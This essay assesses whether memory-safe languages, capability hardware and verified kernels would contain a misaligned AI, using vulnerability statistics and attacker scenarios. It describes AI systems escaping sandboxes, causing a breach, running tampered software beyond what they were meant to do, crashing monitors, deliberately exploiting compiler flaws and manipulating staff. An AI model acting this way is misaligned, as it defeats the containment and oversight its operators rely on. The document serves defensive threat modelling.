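# Would memory-safe and verified infrastructure constrain a misaligned AI?

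## The question, the attacker and the terms

Memory-safe programming languages, capability hardware and formally verified kernels are three ways to build computer systems so that certain flaws, which attackers use to break in or out, either cannot occur or cannot do harm. Such systems would partly constrain a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend and would not accept, but how much would vary greatly with the AI's situation. They would help most against an AI inside a small enclosure with few openings, and least against one that already holds accounts and permissions, because it can log in without exploiting a flaw.

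### Memory errors and logic errors

A running program keeps its working data in memory, which behaves like a long row of numbered boxes, each holding one byte (a number from 0 to 255). The program reserves stretches of this row and finds them through pointers, which are box numbers. A stretch that holds data such as a line of text is called a buffer. Nothing in the row marks where a buffer ends. In C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, the programmer has to keep track of where each buffer ends.

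Suppose a restaurant's booking program reserves an eight-byte buffer for a guest's name and the next two bytes for the table number. A guest types "Alexandria", which has ten letters. The program copies the name without checking its length, so the last two letters run past the end of the buffer and overwrite the table number. Computers store letters as numbers (105 for "i", 97 for "a"), and an ordinary PC will now read the table number as 24,937. The error is harmless here, but the guest has changed a value that the program wasn't meant to let her change. If something more important were stored next to the buffer, an attacker could choose letters that changed it to a value they wanted.

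This is a memory error, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not. The definition in the US National Security Agency's *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023) also covers memory that a program allocates or releases in unintended ways. Suppose Alexandria cancels. The program frees the memory that held her booking and reuses it for the next guest, but another part of the program keeps the old pointer and uses it to read the next guest's details. Specialists call the overrun a spatial error and the use of the old pointer a temporal error. Memory safety means that neither kind can occur, or that something stops it before it does harm. A vulnerability is any flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working way to use it, though for many vulnerabilities no one ever develops an exploit.

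The three defences handle the two surplus letters differently. In a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java, the copy fails because the language supplies the check that the programmer forgot. Capability hardware replaces the bare box number with a pointer that carries its own bounds and permissions, and the processor blocks the ninth letter. (Engineers call such a pointer a capability, a term unrelated to the capabilities of an AI.) Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Here it would show in advance that no name, however long, can reach the table number.

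Now suppose the program lets any visitor cancel any booking by typing its number. The program handles memory correctly, so neither the language nor the processor will prevent this, and a proof will help only if somebody wrote a rule about who may cancel a booking into the specification. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI company Anthropic (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes such logic errors as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. They have always been harder to catch with automatic tools, because the program never takes a step that is forbidden in itself.

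### Kernels, hypervisors and sandboxes

Errors of either kind matter most in the software that keeps programs apart. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory and devices and stops one program from reading another's data, so whoever takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. A hypervisor does similar work one level below the kernel. It runs several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own kernel, and cloud companies depend on it to let customers who do not trust each other share hardware.

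A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Developers build sandboxes on top of a kernel, a hypervisor or both, and a sandbox is no more secure than the layer beneath it. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In a typical sandbox, that base includes millions of lines of code, and much of the appeal of a small verified kernel is that it makes the base smaller.

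### Why the question arises

The case for memory safety does not depend on AI. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency published a joint guide. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive remedy for memory-related flaws, whoever the attacker is.

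The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a bolder claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that mathematical proof constrains an AI however intelligent it becomes, because no system can do what is provably impossible. They added that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A complete checker for Metamath, a system for formal proofs, takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, and people would need to trust only the checker. They also argued that because a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property can't be proved, there is some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

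Researchers dispute how much of the real world such proofs can cover. In discussing provable cybersecurity, Tegmark and Omohundro call it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a system could meet that specification and still let in an AI that uses a stolen password.

Cryptography is a precedent for guarantees that do not weaken as the attacker gets smarter. *Governable AI* (2025) points out that no intelligence could try all 2^256 possible 256-bit keys. The paper attaches two conditions: the underlying mathematical assumptions must hold, and the keys must not leak. A third condition is that programmers must implement the algorithms correctly. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries. Some of these weaknesses would let an attacker forge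 certificates or decrypt traffic, and all of them came from mistakes in the implementation, not the mathematics.

That model could also find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser when a user told it to. So the question stopped being hypothetical in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said in July that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The article adds that OpenAI had described another model's escape from a sandbox the day before.

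### The attacker

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes the danger that malicious people may use a model with strong hacking skills from the danger that the model may take unauthorised, misaligned actions with no malicious person involved. The attacker in this assessment is the misaligned model, but most of the evidence about its skills comes from tests and crimes in which people gave the orders. That evidence is a fair guide to what an AI can do, but it provides little information about how often an AI would choose to do it, which this assessment does not address.

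It is reasonable to assume an attacker as skilled as OpenAI describes Astra to be. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The attacker is also assumed to be patient and able to run many copies of itself at once. In Anthropic's tests, Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of Mythos Preview at once, each on a different file of the same project. This let them search files that a human expert would have skipped because the expert would assume someone had already checked them. The attacker still needs computing power and somewhere to start from.

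A misaligned AI's attack surface depends on where the AI starts. The attack surface is all the points at which the AI can try to make a system do something the system should not. Three situations cover most of the cases people worry about.

**Confined system.** The AI runs in a sandbox with a narrow interface and no accounts. It can reach the interface, the code that processes whatever it sends, the sandbox software, the kernel or hypervisor underneath and the processor they all share. It can also reach the people who read its output. The method in *Containment Verification* (2026) guarantees that no forbidden action gets through the modelled interface, whatever sequence of actions the AI attempts. The guarantee doesn't cover bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware. Engineers propose memory-safe code and verified kernels for those layers, which contain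 many flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each vulnerability could give a program with few rights more control than it should have.

An **agent with access** is an AI that works inside an organisation with accounts and permissions, as coding assistants already do. It can reach everything those accounts open, such as files, messages, source code and internal tools, as well as colleagues who act on its requests. It can also attack the machine it runs on, but may have no reason to. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a case in which AI coding assistants at several companies downloaded and ran tampered software on their own. Their broad permission to install software was enough to let them do this.

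An **outside attacker** is an AI on the open internet that attacks other people's systems. It can reach whatever they expose, including websites, login pages, remote-access services, the browsers of people who open a link, and staff who answer e-mail or the phone. It starts with less access than an insider, but it can try thousands of organisations and settle for the careless ones. Criminals and state-backed groups have started to direct AI in attacks of this kind, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they use teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions. The entry point can be unusual. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a demonstration in which an AI agent took over a recruiting platform after phoning the company's voice bot.

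The access an attacker starts with can matter more than the vulnerability. Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel vulnerabilities that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them that way, because layered defences prevented it. When it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, however, it built nearly a dozen working exploits by combining two to four vulnerabilities.

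### What counts as a meaningful constraint

A defence can be real and still change little. Three tests separate the cases.

*Does it close a route?* A closed route stays closed however much effort the attacker spends, as long as the assumptions behind the defence hold. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, presents this as the main attraction of formal verification, which can eliminate entire classes of vulnerability, whereas patching removes one instance at a time. The agenda adds that verification cannot eliminate all risks. Careful programming in an unsafe language does not close the route. The American guide of 2025, quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025), acknowledges that coding standards and analysis tools mitigate many risks but cannot fully eliminate memory errors. Software written in a memory-safe language can also contain memory errors. Mythos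 Preview found one in a hypervisor written in such a language, in one of the places where the language lets programmers handle raw pointers directly.

*Does the defence block attacks or only make them harder?* Many defences make an attack tedious but not impossible. That is often enough against human attackers, because experts are scarce and get bored. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that rest on "friction rather than hard barriers" to weaken considerably against attackers with AI. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a freely downloadable model turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. OpenAI's Linux run, also from 2026, cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per confirmed vulnerability. A mid-sized company could still afford such work if a defence made it ten times as expensive.

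The line between friction and a barrier is less firm than it sounds. Carlini and colleagues count the random placement of the kernel's contents in memory as a hard barrier, but in their own tests the model got past it by adding another vulnerability to the chain. Barriers can also fail over time, so a defence that stops this year's model is weak evidence that it will stop next year's. Mythos Preview's failure to exploit Linux remotely dates from April 2026. By October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported a remote attack that ran code on Linux without the user clicking anything.

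*Does an easier route remain open?* Tegmark and Omohundro quote the maxim that "Security is only as good as its weakest link", and they expect AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. The cost of a route is the total cost of its steps, and the cost of an attack is the cost of the cheapest route. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI can reach some data either through a kernel exploit for $5,000 or by tricking an employee for $500. A perfect kernel would leave the cost of the attack at $500. If the AI has no employee to talk to, a perfect kernel would close the only route. Where a route needs four vulnerabilities in a row, fixing any one of them closes it.

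A defence meaningfully constrains a misaligned AI if it closes a route or makes it far harder to use, and no easier route to the same end stays open. Whether the same technology meets this standard can depend on which of the three situations it is used in.

The assessment starts with the share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors, which limits what memory safety can achieve. It then measures what memory-safe languages, capability hardware and verified kernels each remove, and examines the routes they leave open: hardware leaks and faults, logic errors, unsafe settings, credentials and deceived people. It checks both sets of findings against real incidents and results from red teams (authorised testers who attack a system to find out whether its defences hold), then combines the figures into an estimate for each situation.

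## How many vulnerabilities are memory errors

The often-quoted figure that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors is sound for large, old software written mostly in C or C++. Among all vulnerabilities published in the first part of 2026, the share was under a fifth, and among those with a public exploit it was about a tenth. Which figure matters for a misaligned AI depends on the software between the AI and what it is trying to reach.

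### Where the 70% comes from

Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE number, an identifier in a shared international list, and most statistics on the subject count CVEs. In 2019 Microsoft reported that roughly 70% of the CVEs it had fixed each year from 2006 to 2018 were memory errors. The share barely changed in that time, although Microsoft kept adding defences against such errors. A year later Google's Chromium team, which develops the open-source core of the Chrome browser, reported the same percentage but counted only the 912 bugs of high or critical severity that had reached users since 2015.

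Both figures may be out of date, because the totals behind them have since risen sharply. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities, three times the record of 206 set the month before. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, reports that Chrome's disclosures in the first months of 2026 were up 563% on the year before, and thinks AI tools are the most likely reason. These totals are not split by type. If the new tools find more of some types of bug than others, a percentage from 2018 or 2020 may no longer hold for either company.

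### What happened at Android

Google's Android team has published a longer series, covering a period in which it increasingly wrote new code in memory-safe languages, chiefly Rust, which stop most memory errors before the program ships. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The series covers Google's own code and open-source code in the Android platform, in both memory-safe and unsafe languages. Vander Stoep published the 2025 figure in November of that year but expected it to change little by the end of the year because Android normally fixes vulnerabilities within 90 days.

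Google has also given the number of memory errors for two of the years: 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022, when they were 35% of all vulnerabilities. Dividing each number by that year's share gives the total number of vulnerabilities, and subtracting the memory errors from the total gives the number of other vulnerabilities.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 223 | 85 |
| Share of all vulnerabilities | 76% | 35% |
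| All vulnerabilities | about 293 | about 243 |
| Other vulnerabilities | about 70 | about 158 |

Memory errors fell by 62% (138 fewer), but the total fell by only 17% because other vulnerabilities more than doubled (about 88 more). It is unclear why the others rose. Android may have contained more code, and researchers who find fewer memory errors may look for different flaws. An assessor who had looked only at memory errors' share of the total would have thought that Android's problem had halved.

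The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors can fall even if the number of memory errors stays the same. If Android had about 158 other vulnerabilities in 2025, as it did in 2022, a share under 20% would mean fewer than 40 memory errors. But if there were still 85 memory errors, as in 2022, and the others had risen past 340, the share would also be under 20% and users would be worse off. We can't work out the number from the percentage alone, but I expect it was nearer 40 than 85, given the earlier drop from 223 to 85.

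Risk depends on more than the number of flaws. Vander Stoep argues that memory errors are unusually powerful because attackers can combine them to get past other defences, including those meant to stop memory errors. If that is right, Android's risk fell by more than 17% between 2019 and 2022. But an attacker needs only one working route, and about 158 flaws of other types remained.

### What attackers use

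Attackers never exploit most published vulnerabilities. *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 5,000 CVEs from January to August 2026 mentioned the Linux kernel, and that Google saw no attacker exploit any of them before a fix existed. The vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited are a better guide to danger than the full list of published ones.

Google's threat analysts publish a yearly count of one part of that set, the zero-days, which attackers exploit before the public can get a fix. They found 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Memory errors accounted for roughly 35% of the 2025 total, or about 32 (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). That percentage is about half the one in Microsoft's and Chromium's older figures.

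The targets explain much of the gap. Almost half of the 2025 zero-days (43) were in products for organisations, and about half of those were in security and networking equipment such as firewalls. Attackers often got into this equipment through missing permission checks or command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as an instruction. Charrier and colleagues point out that injection often lets an attacker run code reliably and is less complex than exploiting a memory error. Attacks on browsers and kernels still relied heavily on memory errors, especially the use of freed memory.

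The 35% figure is biased in both directions. Most firewalls and routers cannot run intrusion-detection software, so analysts probably miss attacks on them. Many of those attacks would use injection or missing checks, so missing them would make the figure too high. Attackers who target browsers have also become better at hiding, which would hide memory errors and make the figure too low. Google also counted vulnerabilities instead of attacks. Several of the 2025 attacks on phones combined three or more vulnerabilities, whereas one injection flaw can be enough to take over a firewall, so the memory-error share might well be lower if Google counted each attack once.

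For an AI in a confined system, the most relevant cases are those in which attackers escaped from a browser's sandbox. In all the escapes found in 2025, the attackers went through the underlying operating system or the hardware's software rather than a flaw in the sandbox's general design. Three of the escapes that Charrier and colleagues describe used memory errors: one in the component that runs Android apps and two in graphics software for phone chips. Another worked because Chrome on Windows failed to check a special value that one process passed to another. The Android series excludes closed-source software from chip makers, so a phone can contain more memory errors than Google's percentage suggests.

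Zero-days are the tools of well-funded attackers. Everyday attacks use a wider set of vulnerabilities, and the best-known list of these is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The catalogue is far from complete. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly exploited vulnerabilities against decoy servers run by the security company VulnCheck. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that only 12 of the 61 were in CISA's catalogue.

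VulnCheck's own catalogue gained 495 vulnerabilities in the same six months. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 163 were in content management systems, which run websites, 68 in devices at the edge of a network, 44 in operating systems and 40 in server software. Content management systems are mostly written in languages such as PHP, where an ordinary programming mistake does not cause a memory error. So a third of the new entries came from software in which memory safety would change little, and only 9% came from operating systems.

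Some of this pattern comes from how people count vulnerabilities. Garrity links the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to a few companies that began assigning CVE numbers to many WordPress plugin flaws. Adding these flaws to the list lowers the share of memory errors but doesn't make C programs safer.

*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), from the security company Securin, compares the types of vulnerability in 40,323 CVEs from 2026 with those in the 1,654 that had a public exploit. Verma gives two slightly different sets of percentages. Memory errors made up 18% or 19% of all the CVEs and just under 10% of those with an exploit. Injection flaws made up between a fifth and a quarter of all the CVEs, and between a quarter and a third of those with an exploit.

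A public exploit doesn't prove that an attack took place, and the 10% figure partly reflects how much work exploits used to take. A person can often write an injection exploit in an afternoon, while an exploit for a memory error in a hardened program could take an expert weeks. Mythos Preview and its successors have sharply reduced that work. Verma gives the example of a flaw in nginx, a widely used web server written in C, for which 37 different public exploits appeared in little more than a week. If exploits for memory errors become easy to write, attackers will have less reason to prefer other kinds, and the share of memory errors in real attacks could rise.

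### Whether AI changes the mix

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) compares vulnerabilities that AI probably found with the rest. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that half of the AI-found vulnerabilities let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-found vulnerabilities low-risk, compared with 69% of the others.

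The 50% includes flaws other than memory errors, because several types of flaw let an attacker run code remotely. Google's main example is a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI system called Hacktron found the flaw on its own, and a group of attackers was using it within four days of its publication.

Google attributes much of the difference to where researchers point their AI agents. Antipov lists the usual targets as critical components, boundaries between privilege levels, C and C++ libraries, runtimes and hypervisors. These targets contain memory errors, which the agents find along with logic errors.

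Anthropic's sample from April 2026 shows how a selection like this comes about. The bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe are mostly memory errors, and they give four reasons, roughly in order of importance:

1. Critical software, such as operating systems and browsers, is in C and C++.
2. Experts have audited this software so often that almost all the easy bugs are gone, so finding one of the remaining bugs is a good test of a model.
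3. Memory errors are easy to confirm, because a tool called AddressSanitizer separates real ones from imagined ones. When an earlier model reported 112 bugs in Firefox, all 112 were real.
4. The team had long experience of exploiting memory errors and could check such findings faster.

Only the choice of programming language is a fact about the software, and the rest describes what made a good test for this team. Web security specialists with an equally reliable way to confirm a missing permission check might have published a very different sample.

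In a later and larger list, the share of memory errors varied widely with the type of software. Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of vulnerabilities that its models have found, and on 2 November it listed 95 CVEs. Of these, 65 (68%) were memory errors (out-of-bounds accesses or uses of freed memory), 27 were other types of flaw, and three had labels that don't specify the type. Fourteen were in web and business software, such as the publishing system Ghost, the chat server Rocket.Chat and the website builder Joomla, and none of those was a memory error. Of the other 81, which were in kernels, libraries, network tools, desktop programs and similar software, 65 (80%) were memory errors.

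Even in C, the share of memory errors depends on what the code does. The dashboard lists 13 CVEs in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, and seven of them are cryptographic failures such as accepting a forged signature. Anthropic had by then reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, and it keeps the details of most of them secret while maintainers work on fixes, so the 95 are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Verma's separate set of about 185 AI-found CVEs has a lower share of memory errors, 50% or 58% depending on which of the two sets of percentages is used.

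AI finds other kinds of flaws in other software. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, the security firm's running tally from its work on open-source projects, includes several in a signed-token library written in Go, a memory-safe language. One of them makes the library accept forged signatures. AISLE's autonomous system for finding vulnerabilities discovered that a medical records program let staff without billing rights read billing data. The Next Web describes a zero-day that a criminal group found with AI and planned to use on a large scale. It was a logic error that traditional scanners had passed as correct.

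Few AI-found vulnerabilities have turned up in attacks so far. Garrity counted 1,061 of them by mid-2026 and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. He concludes that they are no more likely to be exploited than other vulnerabilities, whose rate he puts at 1.4%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AI-found vulnerabilities are recent, while the 1.4% divides all the vulnerabilities that attackers began using in the half-year, including some that were years old, by the number published in that period. A closer comparison is the roughly 200 CVEs attacked within a month of publication, about 0.6% of those published in the half-year. Verma's figures are 2.2% for AI-found CVEs and 0.5% for all CVEs from 2026, though the 2.2% rests on only four cases. AI-found vulnerabilities may therefore be two to four times as likely to be exploited as other new ones, but the numbers are too small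 for much confidence.

One of the 14 is listed on Anthropic's dashboard as a database injection flaw in Ghost that anyone could use without logging in. Of the 126 CVEs from Anthropic's project on the public list by mid-2026, it was the only one on which Garrity could confirm attacks. Most of what Anthropic's models had found was in systems code, and most of that was memory errors, but this flaw was in a web publishing system and had nothing to do with memory.

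So far, AI seems to have helped people find more memory errors and more flaws of other kinds, and the mix in any sample depends on which software people had the model examine. A misaligned AI would choose to examine whatever software stood in its way, so the useful figure is the share of vulnerabilities in that kind of software that are memory errors.

### A range for each kind of software

A reasonable estimate is that memory errors make up **60% to 80%** of vulnerabilities in C and C++ systems code, which includes most kernels, hypervisors, browsers and the libraries they use. The older figures from Microsoft, Chromium and Android are 70% to 76%, and the figure for the systems part of Anthropic's dashboard is 80%. The range extends below these figures because researchers favour errors that a tool can confirm, which probably inflates the recent share, and because some C code, such as cryptography,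 more often fails in other ways. For teams that already write new code in memory-safe languages, Android's later figure of under 20% is a better guide.

For web and business software, a share of **0% to 10%** fits the evidence. Anthropic's 14 cases contained no memory errors, but that alone is weak support, because a sample of 14 would contain none about a quarter of the time even if the true share were 10%. Securin's totals also support this range. Suppose that a fifth of all CVEs in 2026 were in systems code and that 70% of those were memory errors. A fifth is plausible because the Linux kernel alone accounts for about a twelfth of all CVEs. Memory errors in systems code would then make up 14% of all CVEs, out of the 18% or 19% that are memory errors overall. The remaining four or five percentage points, spread over the other four-fifths of CVEs, give a share of about 6%.

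This second range applies to the application itself. The web server, database engine and kernel beneath it are usually systems code, so an attacker who can't break in through the application may still find a memory error in one of them. Firewalls and similar appliances fit neither range well, because much of their software is written in C but attackers often get in through injection and missing checks.

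## What memory-safe languages remove and what they leave

Memory-safe languages prevent nearly all memory errors in code written in them, and Google's figures for Rust suggest a reduction of more than 99%. Most of the remaining errors are in the small part of the code where programmers do some of the checking themselves, and in 2026 AI tools became good at finding them. The larger limit is that most kernels, hypervisors and browsers are still written mainly in C and C++, although AI has made rewriting them much cheaper.

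### How the languages work

Java, Python, Go and JavaScript deal with memory errors while the program runs. Each time the program uses a position in a buffer, the language checks that position against the buffer's length, and the program stops or reports an error if the position is past the end. These languages also free memory for the programmer, using a garbage collector that frees only data the program can no longer reach through any pointer. In the restaurant example, the memory that holds Alexandria's cancelled booking can't be reused for another guest's details while any part of the booking program keeps a pointer to it.

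Garbage collection uses time and memory, and it can pause the program at inconvenient times. This is a large part of why kernels and browser engines stayed in C and C++. Rust also checks bounds at run time, but it has no garbage collector. Instead, its compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, works out in advance when the program can safely free each piece of memory.

It does this through ownership and borrowing. Every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the value by holding a temporary pointer to it. No borrow may outlast the owner, and no other part of the program may hold a pointer to a value at the same time as one part can change it. The old pointer to the cancelled booking is a borrow that outlasts its owner, so the compiler would refuse to compile the program.

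Some jobs don't fit these rules. A device driver has to write to a fixed address because the device expects data there, and a call to a C library passes data to code that the Rust compiler never sees. Rust lets programmers write such code in blocks marked "unsafe". In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues list the five extra operations these blocks allow, including following a raw pointer (a bare memory address) and calling a function that is itself marked unsafe. The compiler's other checks stay on. The programmer is responsible for using the five operations safely, and usually records the reasoning only in a comment that no tool checks. Carlini and colleagues mention similar ways around the rules in other languages, one in Python and two in Java.

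Good practice is to wrap each unsafe block in a function that ordinary code cannot misuse. Rust guarantees that code without unsafe blocks cannot cause a memory error, but only if the compiler and all the unsafe code underneath are correct.

### How well Rust has worked at Google

Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-error vulnerabilities per million lines, according to Vander Stoep. By November 2025, Google had found one potential vulnerability of this kind in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The first density is 5,000 times the second, though Google claims only "more than 1000x". Vander Stoep gives no line count for the C and C++ code, so outsiders can't check the figure of 1,000.

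A single case is thin evidence, but it supports a large effect. If Rust code like Google's produced 5.6 such vulnerabilities on average, Google would have had only about a one-in-forty chance of seeing one or none. Even that pessimistic figure is 1.1 per million lines, about 1/900 of the rate for C and C++.

Researchers have also had much longer to search the C and C++ code for memory errors, so the number found in Rust will probably rise, especially now that AI tools are searching too. If Google has found only a tenth of the memory errors in its Rust code, the true density is 2 per million lines, which is 99.8% lower than in C and C++.

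About 4% of Android's Rust, roughly 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, Google would have found about 200 vulnerabilities in them. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the real number is so much lower. He suggests that the checks Rust still applies inside unsafe blocks help, that wrapping each block makes it easier to reason about, and that reviewers read unsafe code more carefully.

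The one case, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overrun in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. Google caught it before any public release. Scudo, the software that allocates memory on most Android phones, would also have stopped an attacker, because it surrounds large buffers with memory that the program can't access. The overrun reached this memory and crashed the program instead of silently overwriting other data. However, phone makers don't have to use Scudo, and the flaw might have been exploitable on a phone without it.

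Rust also seems to save developers time. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of Android developers. The developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Google did not assign work to languages at random, so easier projects may explain part of the gap. A defence that doesn't slow developers down is more likely to spread. Google has moved Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts to Rust, and has shipped its first Rust driver in an Android kernel.

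The Linux kernel has much less Rust and a shorter record with it. In December 2025 the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2025), announced the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel, a flaw that could only cause a crash. On the same day the project issued 159 CVEs for its C code. The ratio is not a fair comparison of the two languages, because Rust makes up a very small part of the kernel.

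### The code that people still have to trust

In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory errors in Rust's standard library, the collection of basic functions that most Rust programs use. The lab found them with an AI scanning system called Hyenas. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, traces them to three mistaken assumptions in unsafe code:

- **Other code will not stop halfway.** Rust programs "panic", or halt in a controlled way, when something goes wrong. If that happens while an unsafe block is moving data, the clean-up may free the same memory twice.
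- **The caller's own code is correct.** A library function might ask the caller's code how many items to expect and reserve too little room because the answer is wrong.
- **The underlying system behaves as expected.** The library may, for instance, rely on the operating system to return a value within certain limits.

Some of these errors can occur in a program with no unsafe code of its own, because the fault is in the library it uses. Cook and colleagues count about 34,000 functions in the library, of which roughly 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 use unsafe code internally. Over three years, developers reported more than 74 soundness bugs, flaws that break Rust's guarantee for ordinary code.

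Cook and colleagues are running a public contest to prove the library free of such errors. Hand-written proofs covered only a small part of it, so they built a tool that writes proofs automatically. It made 16,748 attempts, of which 11,970 succeeded. That total overstates the progress, because about two-thirds of the attempts were for functions without unsafe code. The other 5,771 covered a little over half of the functions where a mistake is most likely to matter. The tool also misses some kinds of error, including those that arise when two parts of a program use the same memory at once.

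Calls between Rust and other languages are another weak point. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found bugs at this boundary in 37 libraries, including one maintained by the Rust project.

The hypervisor flaw that Mythos Preview found matters most for a confined AI, because a hypervisor may be all that separates the AI from the host machine. The flaw lets a hostile virtual machine write outside a buffer in the host's memory. Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could easily crash the host this way and might use the flaw as one step in a longer attack, but Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit. They consider some unsafe code unavoidable in a hypervisor, because software that controls hardware has to use raw pointers.

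At Android's density of 0.2 memory errors per million lines, a hypervisor of 100,000 lines would have about a one-in-fifty chance of containing even one. Only a few production hypervisors are written in memory-safe languages, and Mythos Preview found a memory error in one of them. The rate in hypervisors is therefore probably well above Android's average.

These findings refute the claim that Rust programs cannot contain memory errors. Kobzol (2026) calls that claim simply incorrect in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*. But the findings don't show that Rust is about as unsafe as C. Kobzol warns against comparing CVE counts, because the two communities treat potential flaws differently. A Rust library counts as faulty if any ordinary program could cause a memory error by calling it, even if no real program does. In C, people usually blame the program that made the bad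 call.

The findings are better evidence of how much the problem has shrunk. In Android's Rust, someone looking for memory errors can start with the 200,000 lines of unsafe code instead of all 5 million. That helps attackers as well as defenders, but defenders can fix the unsafe code or prove it safe, which leaves attackers few memory errors to find.

Memory safety is harder to rely on when a misaligned AI writes the code. In October 2026 someone reported an 11-year-old flaw in Rust's compiler that lets code with no unsafe blocks read freed memory. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) reports that, according to the Rust project, only deliberately malicious code would exploit it. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes another flaw with the same effect, which Anthropic published in December. Such flaws hardly matter when the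 programmer is honest and the attacker only supplies data, but an AI coding agent is the programmer and could exploit them on purpose. A company that runs an agent's code without a sandbox because it contains no unsafe blocks would be using the compiler as a security barrier, which it was not built to be.

Memory-safe code still has many other flaws. Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, ran AI agents on Rust projects, including parts of Chromium, and confirmed 63 findings by reproducing each one. They included crashes, inputs that make a program extremely slow, soundness bugs and ordinary logic errors. A crash is usually much less harmful than a memory error that gives an attacker control. But if an AI can crash the software that monitors it and carry on working, the crash is as useful to it as an exploit, so the system should stop the AI whenever the monitor fails.

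For ordinary systems code, a reduction in memory errors of **at least 99%** fits Google's data and allows for undiscovered errors. For hypervisors and kernels, which handle raw memory far more often, **90% to 99%** is a safer estimate, though the lower end is a judgement rather than a measurement. If memory errors are 60% to 80% of the vulnerabilities in such software and other flaws stay the same, a hypervisor in Rust would have roughly 54% to 79% fewer vulnerabilities than one in C. Any C code beneath it, such as the host's kernel, would be as vulnerable as before.

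### Rewriting old code

Google (2024) argues that teams should start by writing new code in memory-safe languages, because vulnerabilities have a half-life. People keep finding and fixing them, so older code has fewer left than new code. If a vulnerability survives for λ years on average, the share that remains after t years is e^(−t/λ). For example, if the average were three years, half would remain after about two years and 14% after six. A team that writes its new code in Rust and leaves the old code alone would therefore get most of the benefit. In Google's simulation, memory errors fell sharply even though the amount of C and C++ code was still growing.

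This argument is weaker against an AI attacker. The half-life reflects how quickly people and their tools found flaws in the past, and the flaws they missed are still there. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg that years of automated testing had missed. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so old code that is directly exposed to an AI, such as a sandbox's kernel, is worth rewriting sooner than its average density of flaws would suggest. Instead of rewriting it, defenders might use the same AI tools to find and fix the remaining flaws.

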